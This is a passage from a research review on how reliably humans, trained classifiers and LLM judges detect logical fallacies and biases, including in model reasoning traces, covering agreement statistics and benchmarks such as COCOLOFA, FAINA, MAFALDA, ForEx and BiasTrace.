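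Landis and Koch's labels are especially misleading when researchers apply them to a measure other than kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, reports that two clinicians' diagnoses of one personality disorder gave a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. Their agreement is therefore "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. Anna and Ben's agreement on rare errors would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Vach and Gerke argue that researchers should not apply the scale to AC1, because it was made for kappa and AC1 usually gives higher values.

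It is more useful to know how much error a given level of agreement implies. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, worked this out for people who take timings from video. They averaged three experts' timings to get 300 reference measurements, then simulated 4,900 evaluators with known amounts of error to see what agreement each amount produced. A project that grades traces could similarly decide how many wrong labels it can tolerate, then simulate graders who make that many to see how often they agree.

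### What averaging buys

If single graders are unreliable, a project can average several. Part of each score reflects the trace and part is the grader's own error. When the errors are independent, averaging k graders divides the error variance by k and leaves the differences between traces alone. This leads to the Spearman-Brown formula, where r is the reliability of one grader:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

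With r = 0.4, five graders give a reliability of 2.0 ÷ 2.6, or about 0.77, and six give 2.4 ÷ 3.0, or 0.80. The gains shrink quickly. Adding a second grader raises the reliability from 0.4 to 0.57, but raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 takes eight more graders.

US intelligence agencies face a similar problem when they use a detailed rubric to assess the reasoning in their analysts' reports. In an experiment at the University of Melbourne, 15 people with experience of marking essays applied eight of the rubric's criteria to 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. In two hours of training, they discussed sample reports until they agreed on how to read the criteria. The intraclass correlation was still only 0.37 for a single rater, compared with 0.61 for the average of three raters and 0.90 for the average of all 15.

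Removing one criterion from the rubric raised agreement about as much as doubling the number of raters from three to six. The criterion concerned the use of visual information, which raters found unclear and not very relevant to good reasoning. Without it, the agreement figure for three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76, almost the same as for six raters with the full rubric (0.77).

An average is as reliable as the formula predicts only if the graders' errors are independent. If all five raters misread the rubric in the same way, their average will contain the same mistake. Evaluators also need to report the figure that matches how they will grade. If three people label a test sample and one person then grades everything else, the single-rater figure applies. For ratings of the quality of AI-written patient information sheets, *Comparative Evaluation of a New Autonomous AI Agent Versus Frontier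 LLMs* reports 0.236 for one evaluator and 0.481 for the average of three. It also withdraws an earlier kappa of 0.91, which would have given readers far too much confidence in the ratings.

### Comparing models and grading single traces

An evaluator who wants to know which model reasons better can also average each model's grades across many traces, so that errors on individual traces partly cancel out.

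*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) tested how ten models plan chemistry experiments. Each model had up to five simulated experiments to work out which of 20 possible mechanisms explained a reaction. Two researchers with chemistry expertise independently scored 60 traces, six per model, from 0 to 2. One score was for predictive reasoning, which means saying how the proposed experiment would turn out under each competing mechanism. The two experts agreed closely on which models predicted well, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between their average scores for the models, but much less on single traces, where the correlation was 0.65.

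Averaging did not raise the correlation for the other skill they scored, designing an experiment that tests the difference between mechanisms. The correlation was 0.73 for single traces and 0.60 for model averages. With only ten models, the 0.60 is very uncertain (95% interval −0.26 to 0.91), so the difference may be chance. The models may also have scored close together on this skill, so that small changes in their averages would change the ranking. A correlation also ignores whether one expert is harsher overall, so even 0.94 doesn't mean that the experts gave the same scores.

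### Reliability and validity

Graders can agree and still be wrong. If a rubric tells them to mark every appeal to authority as a fallacy, Anna and Ben may both flag a sound appeal to a software manual. Reliability means that the labels are consistent, and validity means that they measure what they are supposed to measure. Low reliability still limits validity. If every trace has one right label, Anna or Ben must have mislabeled each of the eight traces on which they disagree.

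The raters in Melbourne had doubts of this kind about the intelligence rubric. One felt it rewarded reports just for using headings and separating information. Another said a report could score very well without addressing the question. Adding raters would make such scores more consistent but would not fix either problem.

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three assumptions behind the optimism about these standards: that different evaluators can apply them consistently, that high scores go with good reasoning, and that good reasoning goes with accurate judgement. The Melbourne experiment tested only the first. Van Gelder (2019) explains that testing more than consistency is hard because there is no independent measure of quality to compare the ratings with, and the rating scale "can't be its own yardstick".

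Kuroki and colleagues could compare rubric scores with an outside measure because they knew which mechanism was behind each simulated reaction. When they told nine of the models to spell out their predictions, the average score for predictive reasoning, this time from LLM judges, rose for all nine. The models' experiments showed no clear improvement. The change in how often they identified the right mechanism ranged from a fall of 5.5 percentage points to a rise of 4.5, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

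## How well do people detect fallacies and biases?

Ordinary text rarely comes with known correct labels for its fallacies, so researchers mostly measure human detection by whether trained people agree. Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) came closer to having such labels in *COCOLOFA*. They paid 143 crowd workers to comment on news articles, and told them either to commit a particular fallacy from a list of eight or to avoid fallacies. GPT-4 suggested revisions. Two experts with doctorates in linguistics then labelled 237 of the 7,706 comments. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.57 between one expert and the assigned labels, 0.46 between the other expert and those labels, and 0.47 between the two experts.

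The experts' agreement depended heavily on the fallacy. Kappa was 0.74 for appeals to worse problems, which dismiss a complaint because others have it worse, and 0.68 for slippery slopes. It was only 0.27 for false dilemmas and 0.21 for hasty generalisations such as "this firm's projects are always late". When the same experts labelled comments from Reddit, their kappa for hasty generalisation was −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Each sample held only about 20 comments of each type, so the individual figures are rough, but the order makes sense. People can recognise a slippery slope by its chain of worsening consequences. To spot a hasty generalisation, they have to decide how many cases are enough, and they disagree about that.

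Most of the disagreements were about whether a comment contained a fallacy at all, and one expert consistently found more fallacies than the other. Both were still confident in their own labels, with an average confidence of 4.53 out of 5.

### More effort, similar agreement

Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025), in *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, put far more work into reaching agreement. For the FAINA dataset, two expert annotators read 1,440 Italian social media posts about migration, climate change and public health, and marked every passage that contained one of 20 fallacies. After a pilot, they worked in five rounds of increasing size. In each round they labelled the posts separately, discussed their differences, corrected mistakes and updated the guidelines.

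The work took about 380 person-hours. Final agreement on marked passages, measured by gamma, was 0.62 for finding the fallacies and 0.54 for naming them. These figures were calculated after discussion, so two people working alone would agree less. Over the rounds, the annotators' separate labels moved closer to the ones they settled on together, which suggests that practice reduced mistakes. But their agreement after discussion hardly changed from the first round to the last. The annotators were less willing to give way in the last round, possibly because they understood the fallacies better, as Ramponi and colleagues suggest.

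The posts average about 40 tokens (words or punctuation marks), so the two annotators together covered roughly 150 tokens per person-hour. At that rate, a reasoning trace of 3,000 tokens would take almost 20 person-hours. It would probably take less in practice, because traces contain long stretches of arithmetic and planning that raters can skim, but few projects could annotate more than a small sample this carefully.

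Helwe and colleagues, who built the MAFALDA dataset, collected agreement figures from earlier projects:

| What the raters looked for | Measure | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal attacks in online arguments | Cohen's kappa | 0.79 |
| One named fallacy at a time in Reddit comments | Cohen's kappa | 0.515 (0.38 to 0.64, depending on the fallacy) |
| Several fallacies in US political debates | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.46 to 0.60 |
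| Passages that use propaganda techniques in news articles | Gamma | 0.26, or 0.60 after reconciliation |

The rows use different measures, so they are only loosely comparable, but the highest figure comes from the narrowest task, in which raters looked for a single kind of fallacy. However, raters who check for one kind will pass a text that contains another. Helwe and colleagues relabelled 200 texts from older datasets and found fallacies in some that the original raters had marked as clean because they were looking for a different kind.

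They also gave 20 of the texts to four new people and scored their answers against the MAFALDA labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are right with the share of listed fallacies found. The average was 0.75 when any fallacy label counted as correct, but only 0.19 when they had to choose the right type out of 23. On the looser measure, a program that labelled the full set of 200 texts at random scored 0.44, which makes the 0.75 less impressive.

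### Why raters disagree

Some disagreements arise because a fallacy can have more than one definition. Yeh and colleagues point out that "appeal to authority" can mean citing a false authority, or citing a genuine one without any other evidence. A comment whose only evidence is a quote from a qualified virologist is a fallacy only under the second definition. Categories can also overlap within one scheme. In FAINA, 23% of the text that annotators marked as a thought-terminating cliché (a stock phrase that shuts down discussion) was also marked as an appeal to emotion.

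Other disagreements come from missing context. Blanco, D'Souza and colleagues (2025), in *SLURG*, labelled forum comments about the war in Ukraine and had trouble with slang such as "putler", which merges Putin and Hitler. A rater who doesn't know the word may miss the comparison. A model's trace can pose the same problem when it relies on technical terms or on a document the rater hasn't read.

Raters can also understand every word and still differ in how charitably they read it. One comment in COCOLOFA argued that "The majority's voice should be the guiding light for lawmakers" because that is what democracy is about. Both experts saw an appeal to authority, but one thought it was a legitimate way of explaining what democracy means, while the other labelled it a fallacy. More careful reading would not have settled their disagreement.

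Unstated premises leave even more room for interpretation. Helwe and colleagues discuss a candidate who asks whether people are "for America" and then tells them to vote for him. A reader who infers that anyone who doesn't vote for him must be against America will call this a false dilemma, but another may see only a clumsy slogan. Raters also disagree about how frightening a warning must be to count as an appeal to fear, or how rude a remark must be to count as a personal attack. One FAINA annotator marked 147 false analogies and the other 92, even after discussion.

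Finally, annotators get tired, so one may flag "politicians always lie" in one post and miss the same sentence 200 posts later. Ramponi and colleagues had their annotators correct such lapses during the discussions and recheck all the posts for consistency at the end.

An answer key based on what the writer intended doesn't avoid these problems. The experts judged that 12 of the 237 comments in COCOLOFA only looked fallacious, because a worker trying to commit a fallacy had written a reasonable argument by mistake. In other cases, they found a different fallacy from the one the worker had been told to commit. A model's trace doesn't show intention any better, since nobody assigned the model a fallacy.

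### Noise or information?

Most projects treat disagreement between raters as noise and resolve it by majority vote, an expert's decision, or discussion until the raters settle on one label. This makes sense for lapses of attention, which raters would correct on a second look. It makes less sense for the comment about democracy, where the final label would show only which expert argued harder or had the casting vote. In the propaganda study, agreement could have risen from 0.26 to 0.60 because raters remembered a rule or because they gave in.

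Ramponi et al. and Helwe et al. treat some disagreement as informative, so they keep more than one answer, but they score a grader against those answers differently. Suppose a post argues that a carbon tax will fail because a tax on sugary drinks failed. Anna labels it a hasty generalisation because it relies on one case, and Ben labels it a false analogy because the two taxes work differently.

The FAINA method scores a program against each annotator separately and averages the results. If Anna marks a hasty generalisation and Ben marks a different fallacy, a program that answers "hasty generalisation" gets an F1 of 1 against Anna and 0 against Ben, for an average of 0.5. A program that gives both labels gets 0.67 against each annotator, because it finds the fallacy they marked but adds one they didn't. No single set of labels can score 1 when the annotators disagree, so a middling score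 may mean that the program is poor or that the annotators are divided.

MAFALDA accepts any label in a passage's set, so the program gets full marks for "hasty generalisation" alone. Where the sets include "no fallacy", a program that gives every passage another acceptable label scores the same as one that flags none. That is fair to graders who take a defensible view, but the first program could report far more fallacies than the second, which might matter to someone reading the scores. The COCOLOFA experts also disagreed most about whether there was a fallacy at all.

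Keeping several answers doesn't guarantee that the right ones are among them. FAINA has the views of two people, and a third might have read some posts in a way neither considered. The MAFALDA team produced its alternatives through discussion, yet the four new readers had an average F1 of only 0.19 against them. The readers matched one another even less, with a best average of 0.14. The published labels therefore seem to capture a little of what individual readers share.

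### What sways raters

Raters may also judge the same argument differently depending on who they think wrote it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people in the United States 32 comments each from COCOLOFA, half of them with fallacies, and asked them to rate how logical each comment was from 1 to 5. Each person saw one of four labels on every comment, or no label. The labels attributed the comments to a human, AI, a human with AI assistance, or AI with human assistance. Regardless of the label, humans had written all of the comments with AI assistance.

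People gave fallacious comments an average rating of 3.35 when they thought a human had written them and 3.37 when they thought the human had AI assistance. The averages were much lower for AI with human assistance (2.59), AI alone (2.53) and no label (2.40). Sound comments got similar ratings whatever the label. Naming a human as the main author seems to have made people less critical. A penalty for AI seems less likely, because fallacious comments without a label were rated no higher than those attributed to AI. People who saw the first two labels also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28, which fits with less careful reading.

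Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three language models. After correction for the number of comparisons, no two labels led to reliably different ratings of logic. But the models varied in how well they separated sound comments from fallacious ones:

| Rater | Fallacious comments | Sound comments | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, "written by human" | 3.35 | 3.84 | 0.49 |
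| People, no label | 2.40 | 3.84 | 1.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 3.38 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 | 3.59 | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.19 | 2.85 | 0.66 |

The 3.84 is people's average rating for sound comments across all the labels, so the gaps in their ratings are approximate. But people who saw no label separated the two kinds of comment at least as well as the best model, while people who believed a human wrote the comments did worse than all three models. A model's ratings can be stable across labels without separating the two kinds of comment very well.

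People were most lenient towards hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, while the models were most lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people and models could therefore check each other's work. But the COCOLOFA experts agreed least on hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, so some of people's apparent leniency may come from doubtful fallacy labels in the dataset. This doesn't undermine the effect of the source labels, because every group rated comments from the same pool.

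Raters of reasoning traces usually know that a model wrote them, so this bias may not affect their ratings. But it could easily distort a comparison between human and model reasoning if the raters can tell which is which.

Emotional wording seems to make fallacies harder to spot too. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had four language models write 800 emotional versions of 200 short fallacious arguments from educational websites. The models swapped in loaded words or added an image or a personal story. Three crowd workers read each argument and chose one of five fallacies or "none". They labelled about 91% of the originals as fallacious, compared with 86% of the emotional versions. Their F1 for naming the fallacy fell from 0.56 to about 0.48, a relative drop of 14.5%.

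Loaded words had the worst effect on three of the four models, although they added the least text. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because a story sits beside the original argument and leaves it intact, while loaded words are spread throughout it. Another possible explanation is that loaded words change what the argument claims. In one of their examples, "people who don't like K-pop" becomes "people who hate K-pop", which describes a stronger dislike. In a trial of eight models, about a tenth of the rewrites altered the reasoning, and the team dropped the method that did this most often.

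The raters' accuracy also varied with the emotions they reported. F1 was 0.53 when they reported enjoyment, 0.44 when they reported no emotion and 0.28 when they reported fear. The experiment didn't assign those emotions, so the arguments that frightened people may have been harder. Agreement between the crowd workers on the choice of fallacy was also very uneven, with kappas ranging from 0.014, almost chance, to 0.591.

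Knowing how a case turned out can have a larger effect. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to each look for cognitive biases in eight written accounts of how a patient was diagnosed. The physicians belonged to a society that works to improve diagnosis, so they had more reason than most to know about such biases. They could not agree on whether particular biases were present, and they found twice as many when the outcome implied that the diagnosis was wrong as when it implied that the diagnosis was right.

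The accounts were deliberately ambiguous and described human diagnosis, so the size of the effect may not carry over to models. But anyone who reads a model's reasoning after learning that its answer was wrong could make the same mistake. Suppose a model considers pneumonia first and sticks with it. A rater who knows the patient had a blood clot in the lung may call this anchoring, while one who knows the patient had pneumonia may call it good judgement. A single case can't show a bias, so both raters may be relying on the outcome to decide something the text doesn't settle.

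### Agreement on model reasoning

Model traces are often longer than the comments in these datasets, and studies of human agreement on them are small. *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross et al., 2025) tested whether models' reasoning supports their conclusions when they answer multiple-choice questions, mostly about history and politics, in six languages, including English and Korean. The team translated the non-English traces into English and removed the final answers. Human annotators then worked out which answer each trace supported, or marked it as inconclusive. They also judged whether the reasoning was coherent and contained enough information to answer the question.

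Two annotators labelled each batch, for 72 annotations in all:

| Judgement | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which answer the trace supports | 80% | 0.70 |
| Whether it contains enough information | 79% | 0.53 |
| Whether it is logically coherent | 69.7% | 0.39 |

The annotators agreed most on which answer a trace supports, the most concrete question, because a rater only has to follow the argument to its end. Coherence requires judging the whole trace, and two people may notice the same awkward step but disagree on whether it makes the trace incoherent. They agreed on coherence 69.7% of the time, modestly above the roughly 50% expected by chance. The translation could also have introduced some of the awkward steps.

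Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, found that breaking the verdict into parts raised agreement between annotators. They compared two versions of Qwen3-30B, one that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't unless told to. Two annotators read 34 traces from each and labelled the style of reasoning as formal, everyday, undetermined or mixed. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.29 for the reasoning version and 0.15 for the other.

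Much of the annotators' disagreement was over whether to label reasoning "formal" or "mixed". In one trace, the model had to decide whether "the power outage could be due to a storm" follows from the statement that it could be due to a storm or a fallen tree. Most people would accept this inference, although it is invalid in standard formal logic. The model also accepted it, on the grounds that the storm was one of the listed possibilities. One annotator labeled this reasoning formal and the other labeled it mixed.

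The annotators had also answered three yes-or-no questions about whether each trace explicitly used logical expressions, everyday interpretation or signs of uncertainty. Ozeki and colleagues used those answers to rebuild the labels by rule. For example, a trace with only logical expressions became "formal", and one with both logical and everyday cues became "conflict". Kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning version, which suggests that the annotators had often noticed the same cues but combined them into different labels.

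The size of the gain is uncertain because there were so few traces, and the labels describe a style of reasoning, not errors in it. The same approach could still help with fallacies. Two raters who disagree on whether a trace is "fallacious" might agree that it generalises from two cases and that its final estimate depends on this generalisation. But for the version of Qwen that doesn't normally reason at length, the rebuilt labels raised kappa only from 0.15 to 0.19. Its traces contained fewer explicit cues, so the annotators had to interpret them before answering even the simpler questions.

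## How well do automated graders detect fallacies and biases?

Researchers usually score an automated grader by comparing its labels with human ones, so disagreement among the human labelers limits the score it can get. The grader's sensitivity is the share of real errors it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound items it leaves unflagged. In most of the tests that measure both, flagging sound reasoning is a bigger problem than missing real errors.

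### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is usually a small general-purpose language model that developers have adjusted to match the labels on thousands of texts. It labels new text quickly, with little computing power and without instructions. But it learns whatever separates the fallacious examples from the sound ones in its training data, which may not be logic. If the fallacious examples often contain "therefore" or mention doctors, the classifier can score well by flagging texts that do the same.

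Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found signs of this in a classifier trained on COCOLOFA, the collection of news comments written by crowd workers. The classifier had an F1 of 86.2% on unseen comments from the same collection. Singh then gathered 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit, half of them sound and half fallacious. About 60% of the sound arguments contained phrases that often accompany fallacies, such as "experts say". The classifier flagged 64% of the sound arguments as fallacious.

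Singh then had GPT-4 write 703 pairs of similar sentences, one sound and one fallacious, and added them to the training data. One pair begins "He hasn't eaten in 12 hours" and continues with either "so he is probably hungry" or "so he must be a terrible guitar player". After retraining, the classifier flagged 26.7% of the sound Reddit arguments. Its F1 on COCOLOFA hardly changed, at 86.6%, so the standard test would not have shown the problem or the improvement. The guitar sentence is far cruder than the mistakes in most reasoning traces. When the model cites two late projects to conclude that "This firm's projects are always late", its evidence is relevant to the conclusion.

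### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no training examples, but its results depend on the instructions, so a published accuracy figure applies to a specific model and prompt. Singh gave the Reddit arguments to two Llama models. With carefully written prompts, their F1 was 90% to 94%, better than the classifier's 85.9%. When the prompt was only "Does this argument have a logical fallacy? Answer yes or no:", F1 fell to between 63% and 72%, and the models flagged 54% to 74% of the sound arguments as fallacious.

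Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*, found the same tendency in nine models. Their SmartyPat benchmark contains 502 Reddit posts, mostly joke questions built on bad logic, such as "Why do meteors always land in craters?" They mixed these with 502 sound sentences from ordinary web pages. All nine models missed very few fallacies but flagged many sound sentences. Models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, tended to raise more false alarms than DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, which had the best F1 scores. Claude 3.7 flagged "If you are a beginner, it is best to begin with a flat board" as too general, though most readers would take it as ordinary advice that allows exceptions. Xu and colleagues suggest that asking a model about fallacies may predispose it to find one.

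The reasoning models did better at naming the type of fallacy, but this depends on the scoring. Xu and colleagues gave points for right labels and took points away for wrong ones, with more weight on the labels a model listed first. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest. It listed the fewest labels of any model, so it lost fewer points for wrong ones. But averaged over 11 types of fallacy, it included the right label for the Reddit posts less often than GPT-4o did (38% against 41%).

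Some types of fallacy were much harder to identify than others. Depending on the model, graders gave the right label for 64% to 91% of false causes, but for only 9% to 25% of remarks taken out of context. A grader can't recognise a distorted quotation without information about what the original meant.

Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, put 33 older datasets on arguments into a common format. Three of the tasks involve fallacies. The table shows the best F1 that each of three open models reached with any of three styles of prompt:

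| Task | Mistral-22B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide whether an argument is a personal attack | 0.815 | 0.842 | 0.873 |
| Choose one of 13 fallacies for a short example | 0.368 | 0.427 | 0.514 |
| Mark and name the fallacies in election debates | 0.121 | 0.126 | 0.086 |

The short examples come from LOGIC, a dataset drawn mainly from student quiz websites. The debate task is much closer to grading a trace, because the model has to find the fallacies as well as name them. A marked passage counts only if it exactly matches the one human annotators marked, so some of the low scores may come from fallacies the model found but marked with the wrong boundaries.

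Prompting the models to think step by step often lowered their scores. On the LOGIC examples, Llama's F1 fell from 0.483 to 0.300 and Qwen's from 0.402 to 0.214. Much of Qwen's drop came from the set-up, because it reached the length limit before answering in 78% of the items on argument reasoning, and Ajjour and colleagues assigned those items a random label. In one of them, a student demands an A for having studied during a grandmother's funeral. Qwen's output mentioned "appeal to emotion", the correct label, but then went through other fallacies until it reached the limit.

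A judge might do better with a proper theory of fallacies in its prompt. Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz (2025), in *The Facts Speak for Themselves*, tried this with pragma-dialectics, the theory that treats a fallacy as a breach of one of ten rules for reasonable discussion. They used 86 short examples, half from an article by the theory's founders and half close variants of those. An answer counted as correct only if the model named the right rule and gave the right reason:

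| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names the theory only | 30% | 49% | 13% |
| Adds the text of the ten rules | 12% | 42% | 39% |
| Gives a worked example | 60% | 63% | 86% |

The text of the rules helped GPT-4o but hurt the two older models. The worked example helped all three, but in the paper's sample prompt the example breaks the same rule as the test item, so a model could have reused its answer.

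Accuracy was only 23% to 29% on 167 examples from LOGIC, even with two worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4 and GPT-4o classified 2% of the personal attacks correctly. One of the attacks was "Students who want cell phones in school have no idea what they're talking about". To classify it correctly, a model had to connect the insult with the rule against preventing the other side from speaking. The open models in *ArgBench* did well when they only had to detect whether an argument was a personal attack, so the difficulty may lie in matching attacks to the theory's categories.

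### Reconstructing the argument first

Some systems set out an argument's structure before judging it. In the software estimate, such a judge would list "the last two projects were late" as the premise and "this firm's projects are always late" as the conclusion, then check whether two cases are enough to support it. A person reviewing the verdict can see which argument the judge assessed. *ForEx* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems of this kind. Lei and Huang gave language models a tree showing an argument's logical structure, while *Follow My Lead* represents fallacy definitions as graphs of relations.

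Reconstructing an argument risks changing it. Xu and colleagues rewrote their joke questions by hand as premises and conclusions, spending about two minutes on each. They rewrote the question about meteors as "Since we always find meteors in craters, therefore craters cause meteors". That is a reasonable reading, but the claim that craters cause meteors isn't in the question. The question could also mean that meteors are somehow drawn to existing craters, which is a different mistake.

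A judge can also repair a flawed argument by adding a premise while writing it out. If it adds that the firm has never finished a project on time, "always late" becomes well supported, although the model had no such evidence. Long traces make it harder to write out the argument accurately, because the judge must also work out which of many earlier steps a conclusion depends on.

### Formal checking

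*ForEx* goes further and translates reasoning into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It checks the explanation that a language model gives for calling something a fallacy, and leaves the original argument unchecked. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads a sentence and proposes up to three fallacies. For each, it writes an explanation and a rough logical outline.
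2. The system turns the outline into Lean code.
3. Lean checks the code. On average, 36.7% of the code passed at this point.
4. If the code fails, Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the error message and the original explanation, and repairs the code without adding new logical content. It has up to four attempts. The average pass rate was 91.1% after one repair and 98.7% after four.
5. The system compares the proposed fallacy with the human label.

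Huang and colleagues tested this method on 107 sentences about climate change with 15 models and settings, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. For most models, over 90% of the proposed labels had an explanation that passed the check in Lean, but only about 20% matched the human label.

Huang and colleagues say that a pass in Lean shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises as encoded, and one of their examples illustrates this limit. A model called the sentence "There's very strange things going on on planet Earth right now" a faulty generalisation because it draws a broad conclusion from vague evidence. The Lean code includes an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, that any claim is a faulty generalisation if it is unspecific, draws a broad conclusion and rests on vague evidence. The code also assumes that the sentence meets all three conditions. Lean then confirms that the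 label follows. It would also have passed a rule that every sentence mentioning a planet is a faulty generalisation, given the assumption that this sentence mentions one.

The models may have been wrong less than 80% of the time, despite the low match with human labels. GPT-5 proposed 290 labels for the 107 sentences, and most of those sentences had only one human label, so fewer than 60% of its labels could have matched. Some of the human labels also look odd. Annotators marked "Barrie now works for the Climate Change Institute at Australian National University, Canberra" as a fallacy, perhaps because they had seen the rest of the article, but 14 of the 15 models found no fallacy in it.

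A formal checker can instead test the argument itself. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier system, NL2FOL, that translates arguments into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some". A solver then checks whether the resulting formulas can be true together. The step from two late projects to "always late" is easy to translate and clearly invalid, because a third project could have finished on time. Other arguments lose something in translation:

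- **Degrees of support.** "The next project will probably be late" is a modest conclusion from two late projects. If the translation drops "probably", the checker rejects a reasonable forecast. If it adds a rule that two late projects make the next one late, the checker accepts the forecast however weak the evidence is.
- **Word meanings.** "Feathers are light, and what is light is not dark, so feathers are not dark" uses "light" in two senses. A translation with one symbol for both senses makes the argument valid, while a translation with two symbols exposes the fault. Whoever translates the argument has to notice the equivocation before the checker can.
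- **Unstated premises.** A checker that works only from the written words will reject sound arguments that leave out what everyone knows, such as the one about catching the nine o'clock train.

### Being asked, noticing and being persuaded

All these graders were told to look for fallacies. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, tested whether models notice fallacies without that instruction. Their Chinese benchmark, ISFallacy, starts from 1,260 invented conversations that each contain one of six fallacies, and varies the characters' relationships and personalities to make about 50,000. The model plays the target of the fallacy and first replies in character. An interviewer, presented as a trusted friend, then asks whether the character would do what the other speaker wants, and why. GPT-4-Turbo judged whether the replies showed awareness of the fallacy, and its judgments closely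 matched people's on a sample of 1,200 (kappa 0.83).

The five models had an average F1 of 88.5% when asked directly whether there was a fallacy, but without being asked they showed awareness in only 34.2% of cases on average, from 21.4% for GPT-3.5 to 52.7% for DeepSeek-R1. The 88.5% overstates how well they detect fallacies, because the published precision, recall and F1 figures are consistent only if every item in the direct test contained a fallacy. If so, the models spotted about 80% of the fallacies, a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and the test could not measure false alarms.

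The unprompted figure has a problem too, because it depends on what the character says. In one conversation, someone dismisses a proposal to teach philosophy in schools by pointing to the other person's lack of philosophical training. The model explained the proposal's advantages but did not object to the personal attack, so it was counted as unaware. The rate also varied with the assigned personality. GPT-4-Turbo's awareness rate was 59.6% when it played a critical person, 4.8% when it played an insecure one, and 27.1% with no assigned personality. An insecure character might notice a bad argument and keep quiet. Still, the gap is a good reason to ask an LLM judge about specific errors, since it may not mention them when asked for a general opinion of a trace.

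In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether fallacious arguments can make a model abandon a correct answer. Their LoFa benchmark has 1,952 factual questions, each with about ten fallacious arguments for a wrong answer. For example, one argument is that silicon must be the most common element in the Earth's crust because sand is mostly silicon dioxide. The correct answer is oxygen. The test keeps only questions that a model answers correctly and still gets right when someone asserts the wrong answer without arguing for it. The model then receives up to three fallacious arguments.

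On one set of questions, DeepSeek-V3 avoided the wrong answer in 90.4% of cases after three arguments, GPT-4 in 70.9% and Llama-3.1-8B in 45.0%. Llama-3.1-405B resisted only 19.3% of the arguments that relied on equivocation, while GPT-4 was weakest against appeals to authority, resisting 39.2%. But the program that wrote the arguments also included invented facts in them, so a model that was persuaded may have trusted false evidence rather than missed a bad inference.

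Neither benchmark measures how often a model commits fallacies itself, because other speakers supply the fallacies in both. A model could catch every straw man in a conversation and still draw a general conclusion from two examples in its own reasoning. It could also be persuaded by a misleading argument that it would never make itself. To measure a model's own fallacies, an evaluator has to grade its reasoning on ordinary tasks.

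### Grading reasoning traces

*BiasTrace* is one of the few projects to check an LLM judge against people on reasoning traces, label by label. Its subject is social stereotyping. The questions ask, for example, which of two people from different social groups did something, and the right answer is often that nobody can tell. Ramineni and colleagues first had their two annotators try the yes-or-no labels on 12 traces and refine the definitions. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, later labelled the same 100 traces as the annotators:

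| Label | What it marks | Kappa between annotators, first pilot | Kappa between judge and annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside demographic knowledge | Claims about social groups that go beyond the question | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Group assumption | Unsupported assumptions about members of a group | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Overthinking | Excessive doubt, or repeated returns to the same options | 0.40 | 0.64 |
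| Meta reflection | Remarks about the purpose or framing of the question | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Bias acknowledgement | Remarks that the reasoning may be biased | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Outside topical knowledge | Facts about the topic that go beyond the question | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The pilot figures are rough because they come from only 12 traces. The judge's figures may slightly overstate its performance because they include traces that the team used to choose the judge and its prompt.

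Ramineni and colleagues dropped two other labels because the judge's kappa was below 0.3. On "unresolved", the judge agreed with the annotators on 77% of traces but had a kappa of only 0.07. On "missing logic", the label that sounds closest to a logical fallacy, its kappa was 0.18. For most of the labels they kept, the judge decides whether a certain kind of remark appears in the trace, which is easier than deciding whether one claim supports another.

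To see which behaviours predicted a stereotyped wrong answer, the team analysed 125,487 of the roughly 250,000 traces that the judge later labelled, all from two Qwen3 models. Only 0.72% of the answers were biased in this way. Overthinking was the strongest predictor. It raised the odds of a biased answer about eightfold, or about two and a half times after accounting for the greater length of traces with overthinking. Openly stereotyped assumptions did not predict biased answers overall, but did when the question was ambiguous. A grader that looked only for offensive statements would have missed many of the traces that led to biased answers.

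When overthinking appeared together with a group assumption or outside claims about a group, up to 30% of the answers were biased, more than 40 times the usual rate. Even in these most suspicious traces, at least 70% of the answers were unbiased, so the labels are most useful for choosing which traces to inspect.

### From short examples to long traces

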